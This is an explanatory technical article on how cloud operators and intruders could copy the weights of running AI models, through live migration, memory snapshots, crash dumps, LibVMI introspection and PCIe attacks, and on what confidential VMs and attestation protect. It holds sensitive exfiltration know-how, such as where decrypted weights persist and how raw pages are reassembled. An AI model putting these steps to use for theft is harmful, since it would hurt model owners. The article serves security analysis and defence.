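# Live migration, memory snapshots and host access to the weights of running AI models

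## Where a running model's weights lie and what the host can read

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. While the model runs, its weights have to be in a computer's memory, very often on a server that the developer rents from a cloud provider or data-centre firm. The provider's staff maintain these servers with tools that move, save and inspect memory. Live migration moves a running virtual machine to another server almost without interruption. A memory snapshot is a saved copy of a virtual machine's or program's memory, from which it can later resume. After a failure, a server may write a crash dump, a file of memory contents that engineers use to find the cause. Memory introspection reads a running virtual machine's memory from outside it. All these tools treat memory as plain bytes, so they copy or expose any weights in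 the memory they handle.

A copy of the weights is valuable because they are most of what the developer paid for. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for disguising weights in GPU memory, a state-of-the-art model takes months of engineering, large curated datasets and millions of dollars of computing to build. Someone who obtains the finished weights can skip that work and expense, and can run the model, train it further or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. They can also try to train away the developer's safeguards. The owner cannot recall a copy and may never learn that it exists.

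The operator is the company that runs the physical servers, and the customer is whoever runs a model on them. A host is one of these servers and the operator's software on it. Part of that software, the hypervisor, creates virtual machines and assigns physical memory to each. A guest is a virtual machine and everything inside it. The customer controls only what happens inside the guest.

### From the disk to the GPU

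Suppose a customer stores an encrypted weight file on a disk, and a guest that holds the key starts vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. By default, vLLM maps the file into memory, so Linux fetches each part when the program first accesses it. Linux decrypts each part and keeps the result in the page cache, an area of main memory for recently read file contents. With the "eager" setting, vLLM first reads the entire file into main memory. For files on NFS, a common type of network drive, vLLM fills the page cache in advance if the whole model fits in 90% of the available memory.

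From there the weights go to the GPU, the processor that does the model's arithmetic. In the traditional procedure, as described in *InstantInfer* (2026), the loader reads one tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) into host memory, copies it to GPU memory, then does the same for the next. The loader may copy directly from the page cache or through staging buffers, which are temporary holding areas in host memory; *UMLoad* (2026) found both methods in the loaders it examined. If a model is too large for one GPU, a serving program that uses the standard library first cuts the tensors into slices in host memory and then sends each GPU its share, according to *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025).

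There are quicker ways to load the weights. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time, tested a loader that reads many tensors at once and streams them to the GPU as they arrive. The fastsafetensors loader can also use GPUDirect Storage, an NVIDIA technique that moves data from a drive straight into GPU memory. This keeps the weights out of host memory, but it is poorly suited to a file that the guest has encrypted, because the guest decrypts on the CPU, which GPUDirect Storage bypasses.

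Once the weights are loaded into GPU memory, they stay there. Jain and colleagues describe GPU memory during serving as a read-only store, meaning that the GPU reads the weights every time the model computes and never changes them.

| Place | Weights readable? | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | No, encrypted | As long as the file exists |
| Network link to the guest | No, encrypted | During the download |
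| Page cache in host memory | Yes | From loading until Linux needs the space |
| Staging buffers in host memory | Yes | Briefly for each block, until loading ends |
| Connection between CPU and GPU | Yes | During loading |
| GPU memory | Yes | Until the service stops |

Someone who wants to copy the weights from host memory does not have to do it at a precise moment, because the weights can stay there for a long time. Linux does not clear the page cache when loading ends, so on a server with spare memory, a complete decrypted copy of the weight file can remain in host memory for days after the GPU has received its copy. Serving and training software often keeps further copies there on purpose. Loading itself can also be slow. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading*, a guide for people who run large models, says that a one-trillion-parameter model takes up hundreds of gigabytes on disk and that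 a badly configured load can take more than an hour.

Disk and network encryption protect the weights from someone who steals the drive or taps the cable, but not from the host. The GPU multiplies unencrypted numbers, so the guest has to decrypt the weights first, and it does so in memory that belongs to the host. The disk key is in the same memory while the disk is in use, and an operator who finds it there can decrypt the stored file. If the operator's own storage service does the encrypting, the readable data exists on the operator's side before the guest receives it. Encrypted downloads are also exposed, because the encrypted connection ends inside the guest, whose memory the host can read.

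### What the hypervisor's page tables give the host

Computers divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. The operating system keeps page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in memory. In a guest, this translation happens twice. The guest's own page tables turn a program's address into an address in the guest's apparent physical memory, and a second set of tables, which the hypervisor writes, turns that into a location in the host's actual memory. Intel calls its hardware for the second step EPT, and AMD calls its own NPT. Because the hypervisor decides where every page of the guest goes, it always has a complete map of them.

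In KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, guest memory is part of the address space of the ordinary host program that runs the virtual machine, according to *The x86 kvm shadow mmu* in the Linux kernel documentation. *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation* describes how that program sets up the guest by pointing KVM at a stretch of its own memory. The program can then read the guest's pages, including the weights, just as it reads its own variables, without exploiting a flaw or needing cooperation from anything inside the guest.

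One of KVM's design requirements is that "the guest must not be able to touch host memory not assigned to it". No matching rule keeps the host out of the guest's memory, and several other requirements would conflict with one. KVM has to report which pages the guest has changed, because live migration depends on it. Linux on the host also has to control guest memory so that it can move pages, merge identical ones, or write them to disk when memory runs short. Decrypted weights can therefore end up on the operator's disk.

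All this concerns host memory, the DRAM attached to the CPU. GPU memory is a separate store inside the GPU package, and the hypervisor does not hand it out page by page as it does with DRAM. When a guest has direct control of a whole GPU, an arrangement known as passthrough, a plain copy of the guest's main memory leaves out whatever lies only on the GPU. (The distinction disappears on the unified-memory machines that *UMLoad* is about, where CPU and GPU share one memory.)

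Weights are still exposed once they are on the GPU, because the operator also controls PCIe, the connection through which the CPU and other devices reach the GPU. Jain and colleagues cite two earlier attacks. In TunnelS, a host with driver-level access copied the contents of GPU memory through idle PCIe capacity without interrupting the model's work. In Hermes, an observer on the PCIe bus reconstructed a neural network without loss from the traffic alone. An attacker can recover a model from raw bytes in such cases because serving software lays out weights in large, unbroken and predictable blocks, which show where one layer ends and the next begins. *CloakLM* scrambles that layout with little loss of speed, but it does not claim to stop a hostile hypervisor, which could read the tables that undo the scrambling.

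### How long a copy takes

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, has 140 gigabytes of weights. A network link of 100 gigabits per second carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so it can transfer the whole model in about 11 seconds. Real links lose a little to overhead, and reading the memory may be slower than sending it, but the order of magnitude holds. Operators routinely move guests of this size between hosts for maintenance, so the volume alone would not look unusual on the network.

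The same model takes up far more room while it is in training. With Adam, the most common training algorithm for such models, a typical set-up keeps these values for every parameter:

- the 2-byte weight used in the calculations
- a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, to which the small corrections are added
- a 4-byte running average of recent corrections
- a 4-byte running average of their squares

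The training state takes up 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 gigabytes in all, not counting gradients and other temporary values. Copying it over the same link would take about 78 seconds. An NVIDIA B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the 140 gigabytes of weights fit on one GPU, while the training state needs at least six.

The larger figure gives less protection than it seems to, because a thief who only wants to use the model can leave behind the running averages, which matter only for resuming training where the owner stopped. Other conditions during training do favour the owner. Jain and colleagues observe that weights in training change constantly and stay on a few closely managed clusters, whereas a finished model sits unchanged on many rented machines, so an attacker can return to the same data repeatedly and piece together partial captures.

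### Who could misuse the access

The usual reference on weight theft is a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It distinguishes 38 ways of attacking, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose head co-wrote the report. The attackers it considers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. Three kinds of people matter most for access through the host.

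An insider is the simplest case. An engineer at the operator who is allowed to migrate guests or collect crash dumps already has the rights needed to steal the weights, and the theft may look much like routine work.

An intruder who gains administrator rights at the operator gets the same tools. Two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other firms, show how close an intruder can get to that access. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in the first, intruders misused Fireworks' internal credentials, and the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. In the second, attackers used an outside cloud provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own workload there, according to the company's statement in Greig (2026), *AI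 company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Neither account mentions anyone reading memory, but the second breach is relevant here because the attackers reached a customer's machines through the company that hosted them.

An intruder may also start as a fellow customer. PwnEscape, a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code disclosed in October 2026, let code inside a guest read memory on its host. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), a researcher demonstrated the leak on live servers of the cloud company Vercel but gained administrator control of a host only on lab machines. The cause was a missing check on a field in network packets, which a kernel update has since added, and there were no reports of real attacks. The leak yielded about 32 bytes per packet, so reading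 140 gigabytes would take more than four billion packets, even if every one of them carried weights. Full control of the host is therefore by far the greater danger. Underhill (2026), in *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems*, describes another route to it from that year, an escape from guest to host in KVM itself.

A government with legal power over the operator can get the weights without breaking in. Many countries have laws that let the authorities order a company, sometimes in secret, to hand over data it can access, and an operator can access the weights in an ordinary guest. States can also attack from outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a data centre would need to plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. But strong defences against intruders do little against a lawful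 order to the people who run those defences.

### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

A confidential VM is designed to prevent the operator from reading a guest's memory, since a promise not to look does not bind an intruder and may not survive a court order. The processor encrypts the memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, so the hypervisor can still start, pause and stop the guest but cannot read what is in it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary guest, it includes the hypervisor and, in practice, everyone who can administer it. A confidential VM reduces it to the processor, its firmware and the software inside the guest. The CPU's encryption does not extend to the GPU, which needs its own confidential mode to block host access.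 *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that weights then stay encrypted in GPU memory as well. Jain and colleagues instead describe that memory as still holding readable weights, behind a barrier that controls who may access them.

The customer also needs to tell a real confidential VM from an ordinary one labelled as confidential, and attestation makes this possible. The hardware produces a signed report of the hardware, firmware, software and settings in use, and the customer can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. Attestation makes disk encryption useful against the operator, because the customer can withhold the key to the weights until a satisfactory report arrives. Such a report shows what is running but doesn't prove that the barrier is free of flaws. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this field,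 assumed the barrier worked and measured only its overhead, which was 1–3% of throughput for well-configured serving. Jain and colleagues cite latency increases of 10–20% and say that most models still run without this protection.

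## Live migration of ordinary virtual machines

Live migration copies all of a guest's main memory to a second host, and both hosts can read it unless the guest is a confidential VM. Operators do this routinely, and by 2018 Google was carrying out more than a million migrations a month. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* describes each step for Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines.

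### How Compute Engine moves a guest

Servers need security patches, new firmware and repairs to their power and network connections, and much of this work can't be done while virtual machines are running on them. Parts also fail, and if Compute Engine detects a failing memory module, processor, network card or disk in time, it moves the virtual machines to another server before the original goes down. When hardware fails outright, the virtual machines stop and restart.

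Google's management software decides when each guest moves, partly on the basis of how busy the data centre is and how many of the same customer's guests are moving at once. It notifies the guest, waits a while and chooses a target host in the same zone. The target host sets up an empty virtual machine, and the two hosts open an authenticated connection. The move then has three stages:

1. Source brownout: the guest keeps running on the source host, which copies the guest's memory to the target and records which pages the guest changes in the meantime.
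2. Blackout: the source host pauses the guest and sends whatever the target still lacks. For a moment the guest is not running anywhere.
3. Target brownout: the guest runs on the target host. The old virtual machine stays in place for a while to help, for example by forwarding network packets until the network has caught up with the guest's new location. Google's system then deletes it.

During live migration, the guest keeps its network addresses, disks and settings. The interruption typically lasts much less than a second, though the guest's clock may jump forward by up to 5 seconds. The migration appears in the customer's log. Customers can choose in advance to have a guest stopped for maintenance instead of migrated, but Google's software applies that setting, so the setting gives no protection against someone who controls the host.

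### Pre-copy

The source brownout uses a method called pre-copy. Clark, Fraser and colleagues built it for the Xen hypervisor and described it in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines* (2005). In the first round, the source host sends every page of the guest's memory. The guest changes some pages during this round, so the target's copies of them are out of date. In the second round, the source resends only those pages. In the third, it sends the pages that changed during the second, and so on.

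Let M be the size of the guest's memory, B the speed of the network and D the rate at which the guest changes its memory. The first round takes M/B seconds. In that time the guest changes D × M/B of its memory, which is what the next round has to send. If the first round is number 0, round k sends M(D/B)^k. As long as D is smaller than B, the rounds keep getting shorter, and their total time approaches

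M/B × (1 + D/B + (D/B)² + …) = M/(B − D)

Take a guest with 160 GB of memory that changes 1 GB per second, on a network that carries 10 GB per second:

| Round | Data sent | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 GB | 16 s |
| 1 | 16 GB | 1.6 s |
| 2 | 1.6 GB | 0.16 s |
| 3 | 0.16 GB | 0.016 s |

The total is 160/9, or about 18 seconds. If the host pauses the guest after round 1, it has 1.6 GB left to send, which takes 0.16 seconds. The customer would notice only this pause. Pausing the guest at the start and copying everything would have stopped it for 16 seconds.

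The formula assumes that the guest changes fresh pages at a steady rate. Real guests rewrite some pages repeatedly, and Clark and colleagues named these pages the writable working set. Because extra rounds cannot reduce the remainder below this set, they limited the number of rounds and sent the busiest pages during the pause. Even on 2005 hardware, a game server was down for only 60 milliseconds and a web server under a benchmark load for 210. If a guest changes its memory faster than the network can carry it, copying in rounds does not help, and the host may as well pause the guest immediately.

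When a guest serves a finished model, the weights never change, so any copy of them in main memory needs to cross the network only once. After the first round, the target host has a complete, usable set, and later rounds carry other data, such as the requests the guest is handling. If someone cancels the migration after the first round, the target host has already received the model.

Training is different because every step changes the weights. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter training job kept its 980 GB of training state in main memory and completed a step every 10 seconds. It would rewrite 98 GB per second, nearly ten times what the network in the example can carry. The host would have to pause the job for 98 seconds to get a consistent copy. A copy made without a pause would contain weights from several different steps. Each step changes each weight only slightly, so the mixed copy would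 probably still work as a model, but it would be a poor starting point for resuming training exactly where it left off.

### Post-copy

Post-copy moves the guest first and its memory afterwards. *Post-Copy Based Live Virtual Machine Migration Using Adaptive Pre-Paging and Dynamic Self-Ballooning* (Hines and Gopalan, 2009) describes a version built for Xen. The source host pauses the guest, sends its processor state and lets it resume on the target almost at once, then sends the memory in the background. If the guest needs a page that has not arrived, it waits while the target fetches the page over the network. The source then sends the neighbouring pages first, because the guest will probably need them next.

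Post-copy sends each page across the network at most once, so the 160 GB guest takes about 16 seconds to move however fast it changes its memory. However, the guest runs more slowly during those seconds and is more likely to be lost. If the target fails during pre-copy, the source host still has a complete guest that can carry on. Post-copy splits the guest's current state between the two hosts, and QEMU's *Postcopy* warns that a failure on either side destroys the guest. (QEMU is the program that usually runs guests on KVM.) Hines and Gopalan recommended pre-copy for interactive services and post-copy for guests that have a lot of memory or write to it heavily. QEMU can also start with pre-copy and switch to post-copy if pre-copy takes too long.

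The target host has all the weights after the first round of a pre-copy migration, but perhaps only at the end of a post-copy migration. Either way, a completed migration leaves a full copy on the target.

### Who can read the weights during a migration

In a pre-copy migration of an ordinary guest, readable data exists in these places:

| Stage | Source host | Target host | Network between them |
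|---|---|---|---|
| Source brownout | All memory, in use | A growing copy, with all inference weights after the first round | Memory pages, readable unless the operator encrypts the link |
| Blackout | All memory, paused | All memory by the end | The last changed pages, readable unless the operator encrypts the link |
| Target brownout | The old copy, until deletion | All memory, in use | No memory pages |
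| Afterwards | Possibly leftovers in freed memory | All memory, in use | Nothing |

For a time, the source and target hosts both hold a complete copy of the virtual machine. In the design by Clark and colleagues, the source host keeps its copy until the target confirms that it has received everything, so that the guest can resume on the source if the migration fails. Deleting the old virtual machine frees its memory for other uses, but the old contents can remain there until the host overwrites them.

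Operators can encrypt the link, in which case the source host encrypts the guest's memory before sending it and the target host decrypts it on arrival. This protects the memory from someone who taps the network between the hosts, but not from an administrator or intruder on either host, since both handle the data in readable form. Authentication can prevent a migration to an outsider's machine, but an attacker who already controls one of the operator's servers can still receive guests there. Keeping the memory encrypted on the hosts as well requires a confidential VM, and AMD and Intel each have their own way of migrating one.

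### Attacks on migration traffic

In *Empirical Exploitation of Live Virtual Machine Migration*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) tested the then-latest versions of Xen and VMware and found that both sent guest memory over the network unencrypted during migration. Anyone on the network path could read passwords, keys and application data in transit. The paper was not about AI models, but model weights in guest memory would have been just as exposed.

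An attacker on the network path could also change the memory in transit. In a test on Xen, a machine between the two hosts altered the text that a program in the guest was printing. In another test, on VMware, it altered the guest's remote-login program so that, after the migration, the researchers could log in to an administrator account they couldn't access before. An attacker who did this to a model server could later log in and read the weights from inside the guest.

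Oberheide and colleagues also noted that an attacker who can issue migration commands can have a guest sent to their own machine. Where software moves guests automatically to balance the load, a compromised host could attract them by falsely advertising spare capacity. The researchers found two errors in how Xen's code for receiving guests handled numbers in the incoming data, and reported them to Xen's developers. Either error might have let a remote attacker take over the host.

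They proposed making both hosts prove their identity, encrypting the traffic or putting it on a separate network, and auditing the receiving code. They warned that managing the necessary certificates would complicate the software and might be impractical for some operators.

VMware's vSphere platform sent memory in clear text during live migration up to version 6.0, according to Tenable's *DISA VMware vSphere 8.0 Virtual Machine STIG v2r1*, a copy of security rules from the US Defense Department. Version 6.5, released in 2016, added encryption. Its default setting, "Opportunistic", encrypts the traffic if both hosts support it and otherwise sends it in the clear. With the stricter setting, "Required", VMware blocks any migration it cannot encrypt. VMware always encrypts the migration of guests that use its own virtual-machine encryption.

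On KVM, encryption depends more on the administrator. Chamarthy's *Use VIR_MIGRATE_TLS to get QEMU's native TLS support for migration and NBD* quotes a developer explaining that QEMU migrates guests over an unencrypted connection by default. libvirt is a common management layer above QEMU. Its manual, *Guest migration*, notes that migration traffic includes a complete copy of the guest's memory and advises keeping it separate from the guests' own traffic. libvirt can encrypt migration traffic with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, but the administrator has to turn this on.

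Encrypted migration is easy to set up incorrectly. OpenStack, a widely used set of programs for running a cloud, published an official guide to it that left out a necessary setting. Operators who followed the guide continued to send guest memory unencrypted and saw no error message. OpenStack's *OSSN-0089*, a security notice from 2021, instructed operators to check every server and add the setting, and the project corrected the guide. Even when encryption works, an observer may be able to tell which guest is moving and between which hosts from the size and duration of the transfer, as Oberheide and colleagues noted.

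### Why Compute Engine stops machines with GPUs

Everything so far concerns main memory. Compute Engine does not live-migrate guests that have GPUs or TPUs (Google's own AI chips). Google Cloud requires customers to let these guests stop for maintenance, and they can restart automatically afterward.

For most GPU types, the guest gets 60 minutes' notice before it stops, but for three machine types meant for large AI jobs (A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra) it gets 10 minutes. According to Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances*, customers with these three types are also told about scheduled maintenance 90 days ahead. For emergency repairs they get a few hours' notice, or 7 days' if they have enabled emergency notifications. Customers are supposed to use the time to save their work, and the guest has to reload its weights after the restart.

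Compute Engine attaches GPUs to guests by passthrough, and NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration for guests set up this way. Because the guest controls the GPU, the host has no driver that could halt the GPU, save its memory and internal state, and restore both on another one.

As a result, routine maintenance on Compute Engine never sends the weights of a GPU guest to a second host. This is only because live migration is switched off for these guests, not because encryption prevents the transfer.

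### How vGPU migration carries GPU memory across

With a vGPU, NVIDIA's driver on the host controls the physical GPU. The driver manages and can read the GPU memory that each guest uses, so the host can send that memory along with the rest of the guest. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* lists support for vGPU migration on VMware vSphere and on KVM under Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Ubuntu.

On KVM, the guest reaches the device through VFIO, a part of Linux that connects guests to hardware. QEMU's *VFIO device migration* describes the procedure:

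1. If the device supports pre-copy, QEMU repeatedly asks the manufacturer's host driver for the device's data and sends it to the target while the guest runs.
2. When little is left, QEMU pauses the guest and stops the device. Devices that exchange data directly with each other first have to finish the transfers under way and start no new ones. A guest with several devices can migrate only if all of them support this step.
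3. QEMU keeps reading from the driver until no data remains.
4. On the target, QEMU loads the data into the new device through the driver there, and the guest resumes.

Post-copy is not available for these devices. A GPU can also write to the guest's main memory without involving the CPU, so the host may have no record of which pages have changed. If the hardware cannot track these writes, QEMU treats every page as changed and sends it again during the pause.

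VMware calls its live migration vMotion. Before VMware Cloud Foundation 9.0 was released in June 2025, vMotion copied all the GPU memory in use during the pause. For large GPUs this could exceed the default limit of 100 seconds, and the migration would fail. The new version copies a language model's weights while the model is still answering requests. VMware estimates that weights are up to 70% of the data on a GPU that serves a language model. During the pause, vMotion now copies only the rest, which consists of the results of current calculations and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text that the model is processing.

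VMware tested this with Llama 3.1 models. On a guest with eight H100 GPUs (640 GB of GPU memory in total), the older version timed out and the new one paused for 21 seconds. The network speed peaked at 69 gigabits per second, or about 8.6 GB per second. Sending 30% of 640 GB at that speed takes about 22 seconds, so the measured pause is roughly what we would expect if the weights had already been sent. A training job that filled the same GPUs would gain much less, because almost all of its data changes. Sending all 640 GB would take about 74 seconds even at the peak speed.

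Live migration spares operators from stopping and reloading a model, which Denneman (2025), in *Enhanced VMotion for VGPU VMs in VCF 9.0*, says takes 4 to 10 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model, not counting the maintenance itself. He also lists as an advantage of vMotion that administrators can do maintenance without coordinating with the people who run the workload. This is a drawback for the owner of the weights, because a full copy of the model can move to another server without the owner's involvement, and a pause of some seconds may be the only sign of it.

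GPU memory can also be copied when the guest stays on the same host. For instance, when an administrator adds processors to a running guest, VMware creates a second virtual machine on that host and copies the GPU's memory to it.

### What applies to large AI jobs

vGPU migration comes with conditions that make it mostly a tool for companies' private clouds. The two hosts need closely matching hardware: NVIDIA does not support moves between H100 and H200 boards, for example. It also matters which features the guest uses. Broadcom's *vMotion capabilites not allowed when is Unified Virtual Memory (UVM) enabled*, a support article from VMware's owner, explains that NVIDIA disables vMotion for guests with unified virtual memory, which lets a program use CPU and GPU memory as if they were one. If a workload needs full, direct access to its GPUs, Broadcom's advice is to keep passthrough and shut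 the guest down by hand before maintenance.

A model that fits on one server, run on vGPUs in a company's own data centre, may therefore migrate with its weights. The largest jobs usually run on whole GPUs, so on Compute Engine they stop and restart instead. When a job spans many servers, its machines typically exchange data by RDMA, which lets one machine read and write another's memory directly over the network. Google Cloud also does not live-migrate machines that use RDMA, even if they have no GPU. It says migration would severely slow scientific computing jobs on them, and that it is better for such programs to restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of their progress.

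## Snapshots, crash dumps and memory introspection

An operator who cannot live-migrate a guest can still copy its main memory by taking a snapshot, writing a crash dump or using introspection.

### What each hypervisor writes

In public clouds, "snapshot" usually means a copy of a virtual disk without the guest's memory. KVM, VMware's ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V can also save the memory.

On KVM, an administrator can use libvirt's "managed save" to stop a running guest and store its state. The guest can later start again from the same point, as Red Hat's *Stopping a Running Domain to Restart It Later* explains. QEMU writes the state to a file with its live-migration code, so the file holds all of the guest's memory and the state of its processors and devices.

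QEMU also has a troubleshooting command that saves the memory without the device state. According to QEMU's *Dump guest memory*, the result can be an ELF file (the usual Linux format for core dumps), a compressed file or a Windows crash dump. The operator chooses where it goes and can limit it to a range of physical addresses. Wen's *use qemu's dump-guest-meory when vm uses host device* notes that QEMU can write to a pipe or socket, which passes the data directly to another program without it having to be written to the host's disk.

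IBM's *Using virsh dump to create dumps on KVM hosts* warns that the command pauses a running guest by default, and that a guest with a lot of memory may malfunction after a long pause. If a guest has 2 terabytes of main memory and the host writes 5 gigabytes per second, the pause lasts almost 7 minutes, which a customer would notice. The administrator can instead choose a "live" dump, described in Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core*, which lets the guest keep running. Some data in a live dump will be inconsistent, but the weights of a finished model don't change, so the dump copies them intact.

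When a VMware snapshot includes memory, which is optional, the host writes the guest's main memory to a .vmem file and its running state to a .vmsn file, according to VMware. Both files go into the guest's folder on the datastore, the storage where hosts keep their virtual machines. Broadcom's *Converting virtual machine snapshots to memory dumps in VMware vSphere* tells administrators to take such a snapshot when a guest hangs or crashes. Suspending a guest leaves similar files, and Broadcom's *Converting a memory checkpoint into a guest memory dump* describes a tool that converts either kind into an ordinary memory dump. Investigators may not need to convert the files, because Volatility, a free program for examining memory, can read VMware's state files directly, according to its *VMware Snapshot File*. On some VMware products, these files contain the physical memory, the processor registers,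 the guest's configuration and small pictures of its screen.

Microsoft calls Hyper-V snapshots checkpoints. Since Windows Server 2016, the default has been the "production" checkpoint, which saves only the disks. A "standard" checkpoint of a running guest also saves its memory, in a .vmrs file that the host stores with the guest's other checkpoint files. Microsoft offers developers a library for reading memory from these files, and its LiveKd tool lets an administrator examine a running guest from the host.

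### Who can open the files, and for how long

Anyone who can read the storage holding an ordinary guest's memory file can read the file. That includes the operator's administrators and may include the people who run the storage system or its backups. VMware's virtual-machine encryption narrows the group somewhat. Broadcom's *Unable to convert a VMware virtual machine snapshot to a memory dump* explains that the memory file of an encrypted guest is also encrypted, so the conversion tool rejects it. The article's solution is to decrypt the virtual machine and take another snapshot. The encryption therefore protects the memory file from a thief who copies the datastore, but not from an administrator with permission to decrypt the virtual machine.

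These files normally remain in place until someone deletes them, and backups may keep them longer. Operators also send dumps to specialists to diagnose faults. Red Hat, for example, specifies which type of dump its customers must use when they attach one to a support case. If an operator attaches a dump of a customer's guest, a copy of the guest's memory goes to a software vendor with which the customer may have no contract.

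Some dumps are written automatically after a crash. If the serving program crashes, Linux in the guest may write a core dump of it. By default, this dump leaves out memory-mapped files, such as a weight file, but includes the program's own buffers. If QEMU crashes, its core dump may contain the guest's memory, which is part of QEMU's own. Bonzini (2018), in *scripts/dump-guest-memory*, describes a change to a script that extracts guest memory from such a dump. libvirt leaves guest memory out of QEMU's core dumps by default, and Windows offers a type of crash dump that omits the memory of a host's guests. Accidental copies are therefore less of a concern than dumps that an administrator takes on purpose.

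### How introspection makes sense of raw pages

A 140-gigabyte weight file fills about 34 million 4-kilobyte pages, which Linux places wherever memory is free. A raw dump may therefore contain the whole model with its pages out of order. The dump also contains the information needed to reorder them, because the guest's kernel (the core of its operating system) has to keep track of its pages.

LibVMI, an open-source library for introspection, uses this information to read running guests on Xen and KVM. It works roughly as follows:

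1. LibVMI gets a description of the guest's kernel, which states where the main data structures are and how the kernel arranges the fields in them. For standard Linux versions, this information is public.
2. It reads the processor register that points to the guest's page tables. With these it can translate the guest's addresses into physical ones.
3. It finds the kernel's list of running processes and follows it from one entry to the next, reading each process's name, number and page-table location.
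4. For the process of interest, such as a model server, a program using LibVMI can look up which address ranges are in use and which of them belong to a file.
5. It translates those ranges page by page and reads the contents in the right order.

The page cache is no harder to reassemble. For every cached file, the kernel keeps an index of which page holds which part, so an investigator can rebuild the file even after the process that read it has ended. If the customer runs an unusual kernel, all this takes more work but is still possible. Jain and colleagues' point about predictable layouts also applies here, since long blocks of weights are fairly easy to recognise.

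Security companies developed introspection largely to watch for malware, which has trouble hiding from an observer outside the guest. Because the observer is outside the guest, a customer's software also can't reliably detect when the host is reading its memory.

LibVMI can also read a saved memory file. Reading a running guest requires control of the host while the model is in the guest's memory, but anyone with access to the storage can open a saved file, even long after the job has ended and the customer has deleted the guest. A live read, however, leaves no file for an auditor to find unless the reader saves one.

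### Guests with a passthrough GPU

| Function | Works with a passthrough GPU? | Copies host memory? | Copies GPU memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM memory dump | Yes | Yes, all of the guest's | No |
| KVM managed save | No | – | – |
| VMware snapshot with memory | No | – | – |
| Hyper-V standard checkpoint of a running guest | No | – | – |
| Introspection with LibVMI | Yes | Yes, the parts requested | No |

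The functions that fail all have to produce something that can resume. Like live migration, they fail because the host has no driver that can save the GPU's state. A dump is only for reading, so it can leave the GPU out. Red Hat recommends the memory-only dump when a full dump fails because a passthrough device prevents live migration.

On KVM, then, the host can reach copies of the weights in host memory. On VMware and Hyper-V, the snapshot command is unavailable, but the host can still read the guest's memory. Passthrough does prevent one smaller exposure, in which the host moves parts of the guest's memory to disk when memory runs short. The GPU may read or write the guest's memory at any moment, so the host has to keep all of it in DRAM.

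A KVM dump lacks GPU memory because QEMU's developers chose to leave it out. The CPU can see some or all of a GPU's memory through a range of addresses, which looks much like ordinary memory to the guest. Williamson's change to QEMU's code, *memory*, gave memory that belongs to a physical device its own category, because QEMU has to handle it differently, and not only when dumping. According to Bonzini, later changes excluded this category from memory dumps. A host can still reach GPU memory by other means, as the TunnelS attack showed.

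An operator's dump of main memory can contain a complete model even if the model runs entirely on the GPUs, because the page cache can hold a copy of the weight files. On a server with eight H100s and 2 terabytes of main memory, a 500-gigabyte model fits both on the GPUs and in the page cache. The dump then includes all the weights, although it contains nothing from the GPUs.

The customer can reduce this exposure by bypassing the page cache when reading the file, or by clearing the cache after loading. However, Linux does not overwrite freed pages by default, and a dump includes free pages, so it can still capture the file's contents after the cache is cleared. A start-up setting makes Linux erase pages as it frees them, which slows the system somewhat.

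A dump that contains no weights can still give an attacker access to them. It may hold the key to the guest's encrypted disk, a key only a few dozen bytes long, or the credentials the guest used to download the model from the developer's storage. The intruders in the known incidents wanted secrets of this kind rather than large volumes of data.

### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. US investigators and Microsoft link the group to China. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant it also worked for company and government email.

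Microsoft first attributed the theft of the key to a crash dump. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) reported that a system that signed tokens for consumers crashed in April 2021 and wrote a dump of the crashed process. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove secrets from such dumps, but a timing error let the key through, and a scan failed to detect it. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this the most probable explanation.

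On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction saying that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also corrected its description of the timing error, which had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in the dump. Microsoft still thought that operational errors had allowed the key to leave the signing environment and that the group had found it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account.

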